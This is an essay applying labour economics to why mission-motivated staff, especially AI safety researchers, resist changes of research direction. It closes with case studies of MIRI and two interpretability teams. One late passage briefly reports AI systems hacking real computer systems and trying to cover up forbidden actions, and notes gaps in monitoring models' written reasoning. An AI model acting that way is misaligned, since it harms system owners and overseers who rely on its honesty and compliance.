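Besley and Ghatak assume that θ is never negative, so a worker whose employer pursues the wrong mission may not care whether the project succeeds, but she doesn't want it to fail. This limits the cost of a redirection. If the employer moved the researcher with k = 1.6 the whole length of the line, her θ would be −0.6 by the formula. But if θ can't fall below zero, she needs only 0.36, the same as for a move halfway along the line.

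The nonprofit would have to pay 0.36 to anyone else it hired, so a redirected worker costs no more than an ordinary hire, however narrow her mission was. The employer just loses the discount it had on her pay. A narrow mission is enough to explain why staff ask for market pay after a redirection, but there must be some other reason if they turn down market pay or leave for a job no better than the one their employer is offering.

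One possible reason is that they dislike the new work. A researcher might believe that tests for dangerous abilities give false reassurance and so help labs release models they shouldn't. If her θ for testing is −0.1, she needs a bonus of 0.7 and expected pay of 0.42. An employer that values success at 0.7 would gain nothing by keeping her.

She can also cost more than an ordinary hire if other employers want her for her old work, even if she has nothing against testing. Suppose another nonprofit offers her a bonus of 0.5 to continue with interpretability. Since she still values success there at 0.2, that job is worth 0.245 to her, compared with 0.18 for the commercial one. To keep her on testing, her employer would have to raise her expected pay to 0.49, when it could hire a stranger for 0.36, so it would do better to let her go unless she is much more able than the stranger.

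### Skills and shares

Someone who cares only about money may also resist a redirection if her skills are worth less in the new work. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, argues that nearly all skills are useful to more than one employer, and that people become tied to a job because it uses an unusual combination of them. His example is a Silicon Valley start-up that makes tax software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many companies want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably take a job that doesn't use everything he knows.

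In Lazear's model, a worker's earnings are a weighted average of what her skills are worth, and the weights differ between employers. Suppose an interpretability researcher's skill at analysing the insides of models is worth $900,000 a year and her skill at designing tests is worth $400,000. A job that is 80% analysis and 20% test design would pay her $800,000. A job with the proportions reversed would pay her $500,000.

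The loss tends to be larger in a small job market, where a worker is less likely to find another employer that wants her combination of skills. It is also larger for people who expected to stay, because they had more reason to specialise. Both conditions probably apply to a researcher who joined a small field planning to spend a decade on one agenda.

Lazear's workers lose money because they change employers. When an employer redirects the researcher, it can keep paying her $800,000 while she learns, and it may have to, because other organisations would still pay for her old skills. At first the employer loses, because it pays a specialist's salary for a beginner's work. The researcher faces more risk later, when her old skills are out of date and she is competing for promotion with people who have designed tests for years.

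Changing fields can put people at a disadvantage even before they have built up much expertise or a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds such a disadvantage among PhD applicants who switch disciplines. A reference from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of it. Admissions committees' caution may be partly justified, since switchers who are admitted are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional research.

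The study measures how other people judge a newcomer, not how reluctant she is to move. But a researcher who expects specialists in her new field to treat her as a novice has a good reason not to move. Her employer already knows what she can do, so it may be able to vouch for her as a well-placed referee does.

At frontier labs, shares give staff another financial reason to resist a change of direction. Suppose an engineer will receive $4 million in shares over the next three years if she stays. If she thinks moving her team from products to safety research would lower the company's value by 10%, she would expect the move to cost her $400,000, whatever she thinks of safety research. She would also lose the shares by leaving, so she may stay and argue about an assignment that would have led a nonprofit researcher to resign. This could make a lab's staff look more attached to their work than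 they are.

### Telling the reasons apart

The table compares four researchers whose employer moves them from interpretability to testing. Two care only about pay. The other two have a narrow mission (k = 1.6) and start with a discount of 0.12. One researcher in each pair has general skills that are equally useful in testing. The other has specialised skills, and the employer has to pay her an extra 0.06 because she can no longer use them.

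| Researcher | Pay before | Pay needed after | Raise needed | Raise needed once fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about pay, general skills | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares only about pay, specialised skills | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Narrow mission, general skills | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Narrow mission, specialised skills | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Researchers with a narrow mission need the biggest raises, but they end up with the same pay as similarly skilled colleagues who never cared about the mission. A manager who looked only at the raises would think them much more stubborn than the others, but the mission would seem to make no difference if the manager looked only at final pay.

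If free retraining and a guaranteed salary end a researcher's objections to changing direction, she was probably worried about her skills. Her reaction to other kinds of move may be more revealing. An interpretability researcher who has to spend a year explaining her team's findings to regulators gets out of practice but still serves her agenda. She would object if she wanted to protect her skills, but might not if she was devoted to interpretability. If she were moved instead to a different agenda that uses the same programming and statistics, devotion to interpretability should lead her to object, while concern for her skills might not.

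An employee concerned about the value of her shares will probably oppose changes that lower the company's value and welcome those that raise it, including a shift away from the mission towards revenue. She will probably also object less once she has sold the shares.

Myers's evidence on scientists' choices doesn't separate skill from taste in this way. A biologist might ignore a grant for unfamiliar research because she would be bad at it or because she would find it dull. Length of service doesn't separate the two well either, because as a person's skills become more specialised over the years, she may also become more attached to the agenda.

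### When the work becomes part of who someone is

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, offer an economic account of that kind of attachment. In their model, a worker's satisfaction depends partly on whether she lives up to her idea of what someone like her should do:

U = ln y − e + I − t|e* − e|

A worker's satisfaction U rises with her income y and falls with her effort e, as in ordinary models. The term I is what she gains from belonging to a group, e* is the effort the group's ideal member would make, and t is how much she minds falling short of it. An insider identifies with her employer and thinks she ought to work hard, while an outsider thinks she ought to do as little as possible. The insider therefore accepts lower pay and needs a smaller reward for extra effort, much like a motivated agent.

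Akerlof and Kranton cite a 1991 survey in which 78% of American employees agreed that their values were similar to their organisation's. The survey doesn't show whether employers had shaped those values or people had picked employers whose values they already shared.

Akerlof and Kranton write about ideals of effort, but an ideal can also concern the kind of work a person does. If a researcher thinks of herself as an interpretability researcher, a year spent on testing falls short of her ideal. She loses something that a new recruit to testing never had, in addition to the value she placed on her old project. Identity can therefore make her more expensive than an ordinary hire, which a narrow mission alone can't do as long as θ is at least zero. Because the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the ideal, not with its square, small moves are relatively expensive, as Myers found for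 scientists.

Identity can make a redirection easier if the staff identify with the organisation as a whole. Soldiers, for example, are expected to go where the army sends them. In the Air Force guide that Akerlof and Kranton quote, officers are expected to have "faith in the system" and put service before themselves. A researcher who thinks of herself as a member of her nonprofit first, and as an interpretability researcher second, might be proud to move wherever it needs her.

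Staff who identify with their own team are harder to redirect. In *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups* (2008), Akerlof and Kranton consider a supervisor who stops reporting on workers to management. The workers come to see the supervisor as one of them and to identify with the group, which has its own standard for how much work is enough. They do less than the employer would like, though possibly more than they would as resentful outsiders. Akerlof and Kranton show that lax supervision can still be profitable, because each unit of effort can cost the employer less than it would with hostile workers. Research managers can't easily observe effort, so they have little alternative to lax supervision. A research team with its own agenda and plenty of freedom seems likely to form a group identity, and it may then stick to its agenda when management wants another.

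Some organisations create identities deliberately. On their first day at the military academy at West Point, new cadets give up their clothes, have their hair cut off, and repeat a formal greeting to an older cadet until they get it exactly right. Akerlof and Kranton explain the effect of this treatment with the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who have apparently chosen something unpleasant look for a reason why they chose it. Many cadets conclude that they must really want to be officers.

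A pay cut might work in the same way. A researcher who gave up $500,000 a year to study interpretability would like to think she had a good reason, and the obvious reason is that interpretability is important. This is speculative, but if true, low pay can strengthen people's attachment to an agenda as well as select for people who are already attached.

### How newcomers pick up the old mission

Besley and Ghatak's 2017 model of how motivation spreads suggests that ordinary staff turnover could take a very long time to remove attachment to an old agenda.

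In the model, newcomers start out selfish, and each has a randomly chosen colleague as a mentor. Suppose 80% of the staff are committed to the mission, and a committed mentor has a 70% chance of winning over a newcomer directly. Those who aren't won over can still pick up the mission from other colleagues, as can some of those whose mentor cares only about money. Altogether, about 86% of newcomers become committed, so the committed share of the staff rises.

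The mentor's 70% chance of success depends on committed workers being happier than the others because they enjoy serving a mission they believe in. If the employer drops the mission, committed workers lose that advantage and the chance falls to 50%. Besley and Ghatak's equations then imply that newcomers are exactly as likely to be committed to the old mission as the people they join. Replacing staff therefore doesn't reduce the committed share, which falls only as individuals lose interest. If 5% of the committed staff lost interest each year, 48% of the staff would still be committed to the abandoned mission after ten years.

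Real organisations probably change faster than that. People in the model leave only because of illness or death, but in a real organisation those who care most about an abandoned agenda may well resign. The employer can also choose recruits who prefer the new agenda, while the model's recruits all start out the same. But the basic mechanism is plausible for a research team, because new staff learn from existing staff what counts as good work, and very likely also learn which agenda to admire.

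A mission can outlast its founder in the same way. If the founder keeps to it long enough, so many of the staff become committed to it that even a successor who cared only about profit would keep it, because committed staff work harder. Besley and Ghatak give the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. On this theory, Unilever could have profited from keeping the company's ethical stance on ingredients after buying it, though many people doubted that it would. Likewise, a new director of a safety nonprofit might find it cheaper to continue the old agenda even if they favour a different one.

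### When staff think the new agenda is worse

Staff may also resist a redirection because they think it is a mistake, and they could be right, since the leaders' estimate that success at testing is worth 0.7 is only an opinion. A researcher may care only about reducing the risk from AI and believe that testing does so half as well as interpretability. She would then value success at testing at 0.1 instead of 0.2, and would want an extra 0.06 to switch. A colleague with a narrow mission (k = 0.8) who agreed with the leaders about testing would want the same 0.06. Their employer couldn't tell from their pay demands alone which of them has the narrow mission.

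People who know a subject well are also likely to favour it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH grant reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. According to an American Economic Association article about the study, Li identified the reviewers closest to a project by checking whether they had cited the applicant's work. These reviewers' decisions were at least slightly better at predicting which projects would earn more citations. Overall, the benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias.

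This is a reason for directors to listen to staff who object. An interpretability team probably knows better than its director whether interpretability is making progress, even if it tends to be optimistic. But the team may know less about testing, and it has more at stake than Li's reviewers, who didn't have to change their own research if they rejected an application. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a project reduces risk.

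Comparing teams doesn't show whether researchers become attached to their work, because people tend to join the team whose agenda they already believe in. If everyone who works on interpretability thinks it is the best agenda, and everyone who works on testing thinks testing is, at least one team is wrong, but its members may have held that view before they joined.

Letting an objector stay on her old project while the others move would be more informative. That should satisfy her if she is mainly attached to her own work, but if she thinks the organisation is making a mistake, she has no reason to stop saying so. Before proposing any change, a director could also ask staff to forecast what each agenda will achieve over the next year. Researchers who consistently expect too much of their own agenda are probably biased towards it, but if their forecasts are more accurate than the director's,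 the redirection may be a mistake.

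## How committed workers respond when the mission changes

If Besley and Ghatak are right, committed workers whose employer drops their mission will want more pay for the same work or do less work for the same pay. Researchers have looked for these effects in election campaigns, government offices, biology labs and zoos, but apparently not yet in AI safety. In some of these settings the workers opposed what their employer was now doing, while in others they just hadn't chosen it. A safety researcher who is moved from interpretability to testing usually doesn't oppose the new work, so evidence from workers who did oppose theirs may overstate how much she will resist.

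### Working for the other side

For *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) paid 207 Middlebury College students to stuff and address campaign letters for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney during the 2012 US presidential election. They surveyed the students' politics about two weeks beforehand, then assigned the candidates at random, so half the students worked for the one they opposed. The letters were for independent voters in a contested Ohio county, so the work might help the candidate. Every student got $20 for 15 minutes, and some also got 50 cents or $1 for each letter they completed.

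| Average letters completed | Flat $20 | $20 plus a payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| For the candidate they opposed | 6.33 | 11.75 |
| For the candidate they preferred | 14.65 | 16.57 |

On flat pay, students did less than half as much work for the candidate they opposed as for the one they supported. Paying per letter raised opponents' output by 86% and supporters' by only 13%. This increase brought opponents about two-thirds of the way to supporters' flat-pay output. But if the campaign paid everyone per letter, the gap would shrink only from 8.3 letters to 4.8, because supporters would produce a little more too.

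Paying opponents 50 cents a letter on top of the flat payment cut the total cost of each of their letters from $3.16 to about $2.20, which was still more than the $1.37 per letter for supporters on flat pay alone. Gerhards found signs that high pay weakened the motivation of humanitarian workers, but Carpenter and Gong found no such signs among their students.

This experiment separates the effect of mission from the effects of pay and skill very well, because it randomly assigned students their candidate and terms of work, and the task was the same for both candidates. Before the campaign work, all the students spent 15 minutes stuffing letters to donors for their own college, without pay. Those who would later work for the candidate they opposed completed about 14 letters each, the same as the other students. They then completed about six each for that candidate, for $20.

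About 41% of the opponents on flat pay took the $20 and refused to complete any letters, while only one supporter in the whole experiment did that. These refusals account for at least half of the gap in output between supporters and opponents on flat pay. An ordinary employer would notice a worker who did nothing and would probably fire her, so the experiment may overstate how much output an employer would lose. Opponents who did some work on flat pay averaged 10.8 letters, compared with about 15 for supporters. That 28% shortfall may be closer to what an employer would see, although it presumably leaves out the students most hostile to the candidate, because they refused to work.

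### Opposition and indifference

In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers who don't share the mission are merely indifferent to it, but many of these students were not. In the earlier survey, each student could divide $100 between themselves and a candidate's campaign, and Carpenter and Gong carried out the choices of five people picked at random. They treat the roughly half of students who gave nothing to either candidate as indifferent. Across all pay schemes, indifferent students completed 12.8 letters on average, compared with 15.8 for supporters and 7.3 for opponents.

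By these figures, an employer would lose three letters per person if its staff went from supporting its mission to not caring, and another five and a half if they went on to oppose the new mission. Other experiments that Carpenter and Gong cite also find fairly modest gains from a good match, between 10% and 32%. The comparison with indifferent students is weaker than the rest of the experiment because nobody can assign indifference at random. Some students who kept the $100 may have cared a lot about the election but wanted the money more.

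Among students working for their own candidate, the more committed ones, who had given more money, did not complete more letters. Among those working for the other candidate, each extra $10 given was associated with about 5% fewer letters. If this applied to jobs, an employer that expects to change its mission would do better to hire mildly committed people than fervent ones. However, nobody can stuff letters much faster than one a minute for long, so the fervent supporters had little room to outperform the others. They might also have accepted lower pay, which the experiment did not test.

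Carpenter and Gong also placed students and candidates on a seven-point political scale. Students one point away from the candidate they worked for did as much as those with no distance. Those three points away completed 5.6 fewer letters, and those five or more points away completed about eight fewer. With only two candidates, a short distance nearly always meant working for one's own side and a long one meant working for the other. The experiment didn't test how students would respond to a slightly different version of a candidate they liked, so it doesn't show whether an employer can make small changes to its mission without reducing workers' effort.

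### Officials who outlast their president

The US government changes many of its priorities when a new party wins the White House, but most of its staff keep their jobs. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked personnel records to voter registrations to identify which officials belonged to the president's party. They studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose the government's suppliers and monitor their work. They compared how the same officer performed under presidents of her own party and the other party, using about 1.1 million contracts.

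The average contract cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1.1% of the contract's original value. On a $1 million contract, that would add $11,000 to a typical overrun of $186,000, an increase of about 6%. The effect was larger, at 1.8% of the original value, for contracts worth at least $25,000, which leave more to the officer's judgement. Among longer contracts, delays were also longer when the parties differed.

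Skill can't easily explain this, since an officer knows as much about purchasing the day after an inauguration as the day before. Pay can't either, because civil servants of the president's party earned almost exactly the same as they did under the other party. Spenkuch and colleagues also found no sign that managers gave mismatched officers more contracts or harder ones, or promoted them less often for good work. The most likely remaining explanation is that mismatched officers cared less about the work, perhaps partly because they got on less well with their new bosses. Federal employees who probably shared the president's politics reported more trust and more useful feedback from supervisors, though these differences were smaller than the differences in morale.

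The 6% increase in overruns is far smaller than the effect in the letter-stuffing experiment. The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference. Someone who arranges the removal of hazardous waste does much the same job under either party. Civil servants also know when they join that they will serve presidents they didn't vote for, so people who couldn't stand that may never apply. A researcher who joined a nonprofit because it studied interpretability had no such warning, and she might react more strongly if the nonprofit dropped that work.

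The officers did not get used to the mismatch. The gap in overruns appeared in the year the new administration began to matter for their contracts and lasted for the rest of the term. They may have had little reason to adapt because the next election could bring their own party back, whereas staff at a nonprofit that has closed a research programme can't count on a similar reversal.

Few officials quit, either. Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in departures across the civil service around changes of president, although press reports described staff at the Environmental Protection Agency leaking documents and resigning when the Trump administration reversed environmental rules. Only senior career executives left in unusual numbers, at the end of the Obama administration. Most civil servants presumably valued their long-term careers too much to leave over one president, and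 some hoped to influence policy from inside. One senior diplomat who resigned over the withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement urged his colleagues to stay so that they could do this. An employer that counts only resignations could therefore miss most of the harm from a change of direction.

Each change of president also improved the work of officers whose party had won. The improvement was about as large for Democrats when Obama replaced Bush as for Republicans when Trump replaced Obama. In a workforce with mixed views, gains among some staff partly offset losses among others. A nonprofit that has hired only people who believe in its current agenda would see few such gains if that agenda changed.

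### The price of a new research topic

Working under a different president or candidate is a poor proxy for working on a different research agenda, because many people think the other side's victory would do harm. Myers's work on biomedical scientists is a closer comparison, since a virologist who switches from one vaccine to another is still trying to prevent disease.

Scientists can apply for NIH grants on topics the agency has chosen, or they can propose almost any topic in its open competition. Applicants for the chosen topics were more likely to win, and their grants were larger. If changing topic had no drawbacks for scientists, more of them would have applied until that advantage disappeared. The remaining advantage therefore measures how large those drawbacks are.

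To estimate the cost, Myers compared how much a scientist's likelihood of applying rose with the money on offer and with the topic's similarity to her earlier papers. He had to allow for competition, because large sums attract many rivals, and a scientist who wants the money may not apply if she expects to lose.

Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity took a fourfold increase in expected funding, which the 2018 version of his paper put at an extra $1 million a year. His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away. She would have to expect about four times as much funding to find the second project as attractive as the first. To an outsider, the two projects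 sound like the same job, and moving from interpretability to testing sounds like a bigger change than moving to either of them.

The fourfold figure refers to grant money, which pays for laboratories, equipment and assistants. The scientist can't keep most of it, so the figure doesn't mean that she would want four times her salary. An AI safety researcher also needs less new equipment than the scientist does when she changes topic, because both kinds of AI work run on much the same computers.

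The price reflects the virologist's skills and tastes, and also their beliefs, since they may think the new vaccine will never work. Myers acknowledges that his estimate covers preferences and habits of thought as well as equipment, which often costs more than $100,000 for a single machine.

Doubts about the topic may matter more than usual here because of how the NIH chose what to fund. Its staff told Myers they used the offers to fill gaps in their portfolio. The director of its mental health institute wrote that some of the money went to neglected fields and to risky research that might do badly in ordinary peer review. Scientists may have had good reasons to neglect some of those topics, in which case they would want extra money to do research they expected to fail.

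The people already in a field can also keep a scientist out of it. Myers cites research showing that after a scientist dies prematurely, people from neighbouring fields move into that scientist's area. They had apparently been willing to move already, but competition or the people who controlled the field had deterred them.

Learning and equipment may make up a good part of the price. In a lecture, *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) reports that scientists who change direction for one of these grants tend to stay with the new topic. A scientist who still preferred her old topic would have a reason to go back when the money ran out, whereas one who had already learned the new topic would not have to learn it again. But this is only weak evidence that skill matters more than taste, because the scientists who applied were probably those who minded changing least, and some may have grown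 fond of the new topic.

Some reluctance to move may be useful. Myers's lecture discusses an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu that scientists who follow rewards will put too little effort into approaches that aren't rewarded yet but might matter later. Scientists who are stuck in an unfashionable field help correct this if the field turns out to be valuable. If every interpretability researcher switched to testing as soon as testing looked better, few people would be left to continue interpretability work if that judgement proved wrong. Reluctance to move benefits the field more than it benefits any one nonprofit, which still has to pay people whose work it no longer wants.

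### Zookeepers and the managers they judge

Zookeepers often accept low pay for hard and sometimes dangerous work. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers about what their work meant to them, then tested the ideas from those interviews in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. Many keepers described their work as a calling, which they saw partly as a duty, much as the Protestant reformers did, and not just as a way to be happy.

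Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling were more willing to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort. They also found more meaning in their occupation, identified with it more closely and held their zoo to a higher standard. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson warns that in any organisation with strong values, "feeling that your work is a calling can complicate things".

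The staff who accept the lowest pay may therefore be the hardest to satisfy. A zookeeper who works for less because she thinks the animals need her believes she has given the zoo something, and she may feel cheated if her managers spend the savings on a gift shop. She might not object to moving from elephants to reptiles if the reptiles were worse off, unless she had taken the job to work with elephants.

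Bunderson and Thompson did not test either reaction. They surveyed zookeepers about their attitudes but did not follow a zoo through a change of mission, so they can't separate the effect of a sense of calling from the effects of other differences between keepers. They also can't tell whether people with a calling accept low pay or whether cognitive dissonance leads people on low pay to see their work as a calling. Thompson's warning is plausible for AI safety, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from campaigns and procurement.

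### What people identify with

The zookeepers identified with an occupation, and a manager who wants to change direction would probably prefer staff to identify with the organisation. But identification with an organisation can also weaken when its leadership changes. Spenkuch and colleagues used 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal employees between 2006 and 2020. The survey didn't ask about party, so they estimated how likely each person was to be a Democrat from their sex, minority status and department. Under Democratic presidents, employees who were more likely to be Democrats identified more with their department's mission, said their work was more important and said they were more willing to put in extra effort.

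These people's departments hadn't changed, so a strong attachment to an employer seems to depend partly on what its leaders are trying to do. Identification can therefore lead workers to resist a change or to support it. An environmental official who identifies strongly with protecting rivers will probably fight a new administrator who weakens pollution rules and work late for one who strengthens them, although both are changing the agency's direction. A colleague who doesn't care about rivers wouldn't do much to resist or help either administrator.

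The survey can't show whether strong identification comes before support for a change or results from it. Respondents were anonymous, so Spenkuch and colleagues couldn't follow the same people from one administration to the next. Some may have said they believed in the mission because they were pleased about the election. A better study would measure identification before anyone knew a change was coming, then compare it with each person's later support for the change.

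Workers also seem to care about their employer's motives. *What drives motivated agents* reports an experiment on whether people work harder because their work benefits a mission they support or because their employer has chosen the same mission. Having an employer who shared their mission mattered most, and working for a mission they supported did not produce the full effect on its own.

If the same is true of researchers, a director who closes an interpretability team could keep much of the team's goodwill by convincing them that she still cares about reducing the risk from AI. She might lose it if she left every project alone but seemed to care mostly about revenue. However, people in an experiment haven't spent years on one method or built a reputation with it, so they may care about an employer's motives mainly because they have no research agenda of their own to lose.

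### Redirection, mission drift and a direct test

The studies that isolate the mission best are mostly about something closer to mission drift than to redirection.

| Study | What changed | Did pay and skill stay the same? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Gong | The candidate people worked for | Yes | Mission drift |
| Spenkuch and colleagues | The president's party | Yes, very nearly | Mission drift |
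| Myers | The research topic | No | Redirection |
| Bunderson and Thompson | Nothing | No | Mission drift, indirectly |

A Democrat who stuffs letters for Romney is working for a goal she opposes, rather than pursuing her old goal by a new method. She is in a similar position to a safety researcher whose employer now wants her to help build products she thinks are dangerous. There is good evidence that such a person will work less hard, and extra pay seems to solve only part of the problem. *What drives motivated agents* also applies mainly to mission drift, because it is about whether the employer shares the worker's goal.

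Only Myers measures anything like a redirection, and the price he estimates includes the effects of skill, equipment and doubts about the new topic. It is therefore still uncertain whether people with a narrow mission resist redirection more than one would expect from their pay and skills. There are theoretical reasons to expect that they do, and nothing in these studies contradicts this. But the difficulty of learning a new subject could explain Myers's whole result.

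A direct test would vary how the employer describes the mission while keeping pay and skill fixed. For example, a health charity could hire 400 people for a month of data entry at the same wage. It could tell a random half that their mission is to protect children from malaria with bed nets, and the rest that their mission is to save children's lives and that they will begin with records about bed nets. After two weeks, it would move most of each group to records about vitamin supplements, which need the same typing. The others would stay on bed net records to show how much people slow down from boredom alone.

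If the people given the narrow description slowed down more after the move, or wanted a higher wage to continue, the description would be the likely cause. The charity should give the descriptions only after hiring, because adverts with different missions would attract different people. It could then repeat the experiment with the descriptions in the adverts, to see how much differences in who applies add to the effect.

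A survey of the pay AI safety researchers would accept could answer similar questions by using hypothetical jobs. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen terms and asked how it would affect their research. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. This suggests that job security can affect how researchers respond to an offer, so a survey about redirection should also hold it fixed. The survey could vary the jobs' salaries, training periods and mission descriptions, then ask people how much pay they would need to change agenda later.

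Both designs have weaknesses. People can misjudge how they would react to a hypothetical move. Data-entry workers also won't become as attached to bed nets in two weeks as a researcher may become to interpretability in five years, so if they switched happily, that would not show that the researcher would too.

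## Changes of direction in AI safety organisations

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI safety researchers, but several organisations that employ them have publicly changed direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic redirected their research while keeping the same broad goal. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused their company as a whole of mission drift.

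Researchers' choices after their organisation changes direction give only a rough idea of what they cared about, because people can't always get the job they want. A researcher who loses her job and continues the same agenda elsewhere was probably attached to it, or had skills that were worth little in other work. If she pursues the same goal in another way, the goal probably mattered more to her than the agenda.

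### MIRI's move from research to policy

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It had spent most of the previous decade on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that the field was very unlikely to solve this problem in time to prevent human extinction. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons for the change: MIRI had less hope for alignment research and more hope for an international agreement to slow AI down.

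MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It later spent years building communities of people interested in the risks from AI, then moved to mathematical theory in 2013 and to engineering-heavy research in 2017. Bourgon cited the motto "keep your identity small" and wrote that MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

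An organisation with such a broad mission should find it easy to change direction, and MIRI's leaders apparently did. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had set up MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which studied mathematically how an ideal intelligent agent would reason. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, they grew more pessimistic about this work producing significant results in time, and turned to other priorities. They later wrote a bestselling book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a post with the same main title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by asking where to go next.

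The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, and its members planned to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but they decided against both options.

Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, described the result in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). MIRI had eliminated the team, and he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work rather than pivot. He mostly expected to do so, and to keep studying when a self-modifying AI system would preserve the properties that make it safe. He invited readers to support him through Patreon, a site for regular small donations.

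Pay is a poor explanation for Demski's decision, since someone who asks readers to fund his research is unlikely to be seeking a lab salary. Skill is a better explanation, because MIRI now needed people who could write for policymakers and the public, and a mathematician has no special advantage at that. MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) describes a year of hiring and training staff for the new teams. Belief probably mattered too, because Demski described returning to his research as "getting back to thinking about the most important things", while Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in it.

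Demski's skills and beliefs are enough to explain what he did, though he may also have identified strongly with his agenda. MIRI closed the team, so there is no public sign that its members refused a new assignment. Demski said he was still interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research, which suggests he wasn't devoted to theory alone.

One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the January announcement. They accepted that policy and communication could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research. They wanted it to do more technical work in support of regulation, such as developing safety standards, and to draw on its experience in Agent Foundations. That would have been a smaller change for the researchers than the one Bourgon announced. MIRI did create a technical governance team, which commented on the US government's draft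 guidance on AI risk, but MIRI still parted ways with the theorists.

The departing researchers had trouble finding a new place to work. In a discussion of MIRI's newsletter on the forum LessWrong, one sympathiser wrote that they had drafted an open letter against dropping the team. After talking with its members, the sympathiser decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". A network set up to support the researchers received only relatively small grants, and most of them seemed likely to apply for funding separately.

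MIRI had about $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. But it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for policy work. Donors, like employees, may care about only a narrow mission, and they can withdraw more easily because they don't need to find another job.

Some of the people who stayed continued to admire the old work. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, Duncan Sabien, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". Sabien also thought that a large research project in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. People may find it easier to give up an agenda if they can still think well of it, since they needn't conclude that they wasted their time.

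### Two interpretability teams that redirected themselves

On 1 December 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that the team had changed its approach over the previous year. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a model by finding out what its parts do and how they work together. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that they were giving up the ambitious version of this project. Instead, they would choose problems that matter directly for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most mental work) and check their progress on tasks with measurable results.

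Neel Nanda gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic researchers had been trying to make a Claude model behave as though it weren't being tested. A simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. If simple methods solve real problems, a complete understanding of the model is less urgent.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift mostly to growing demand for such work. Claude and other AI systems had hacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed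 to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only that reasoning could miss more.

These two teams are the best evidence that specialists do not always defend their agenda. They knew the old approach as well as anyone and probably owed much of their reputation to it, yet they announced the change themselves. The best explanation seems to be that they changed their minds, because both gave specific reasons for expecting more from the new work.

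The new work was also fairly close to the old. The DeepMind researchers say their skills and tools carry over to it, and members of both teams still study the same kinds of models. They presumably kept their salaries and shares as well. In the version of Besley and Ghatak's model that places missions on a line, even people with fairly narrow missions lose little from a short move. A move from theory to political communication at MIRI would have been much longer. So it's hard to tell whether the interpretability researchers had broader missions than the theorists or just had less to give up.

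The eight people on the DeepMind team also chose the change themselves. Besley and Ghatak expect morale to suffer when an outsider imposes a mission on an organisation, and the same may be true of a team. If DeepMind's executives had ordered the team to stop reverse-engineering models, the team might have defended its old agenda. A manager can't assume that staff who chose their own change of direction would accept someone else's plan as readily.

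Many other researchers had not made this move when the DeepMind team announced it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked in the category that includes pragmatic interpretability, compared with 100 to 200 in reverse engineering. These are rough guesses from the year of the announcement, so they can't show how many people followed the team later.

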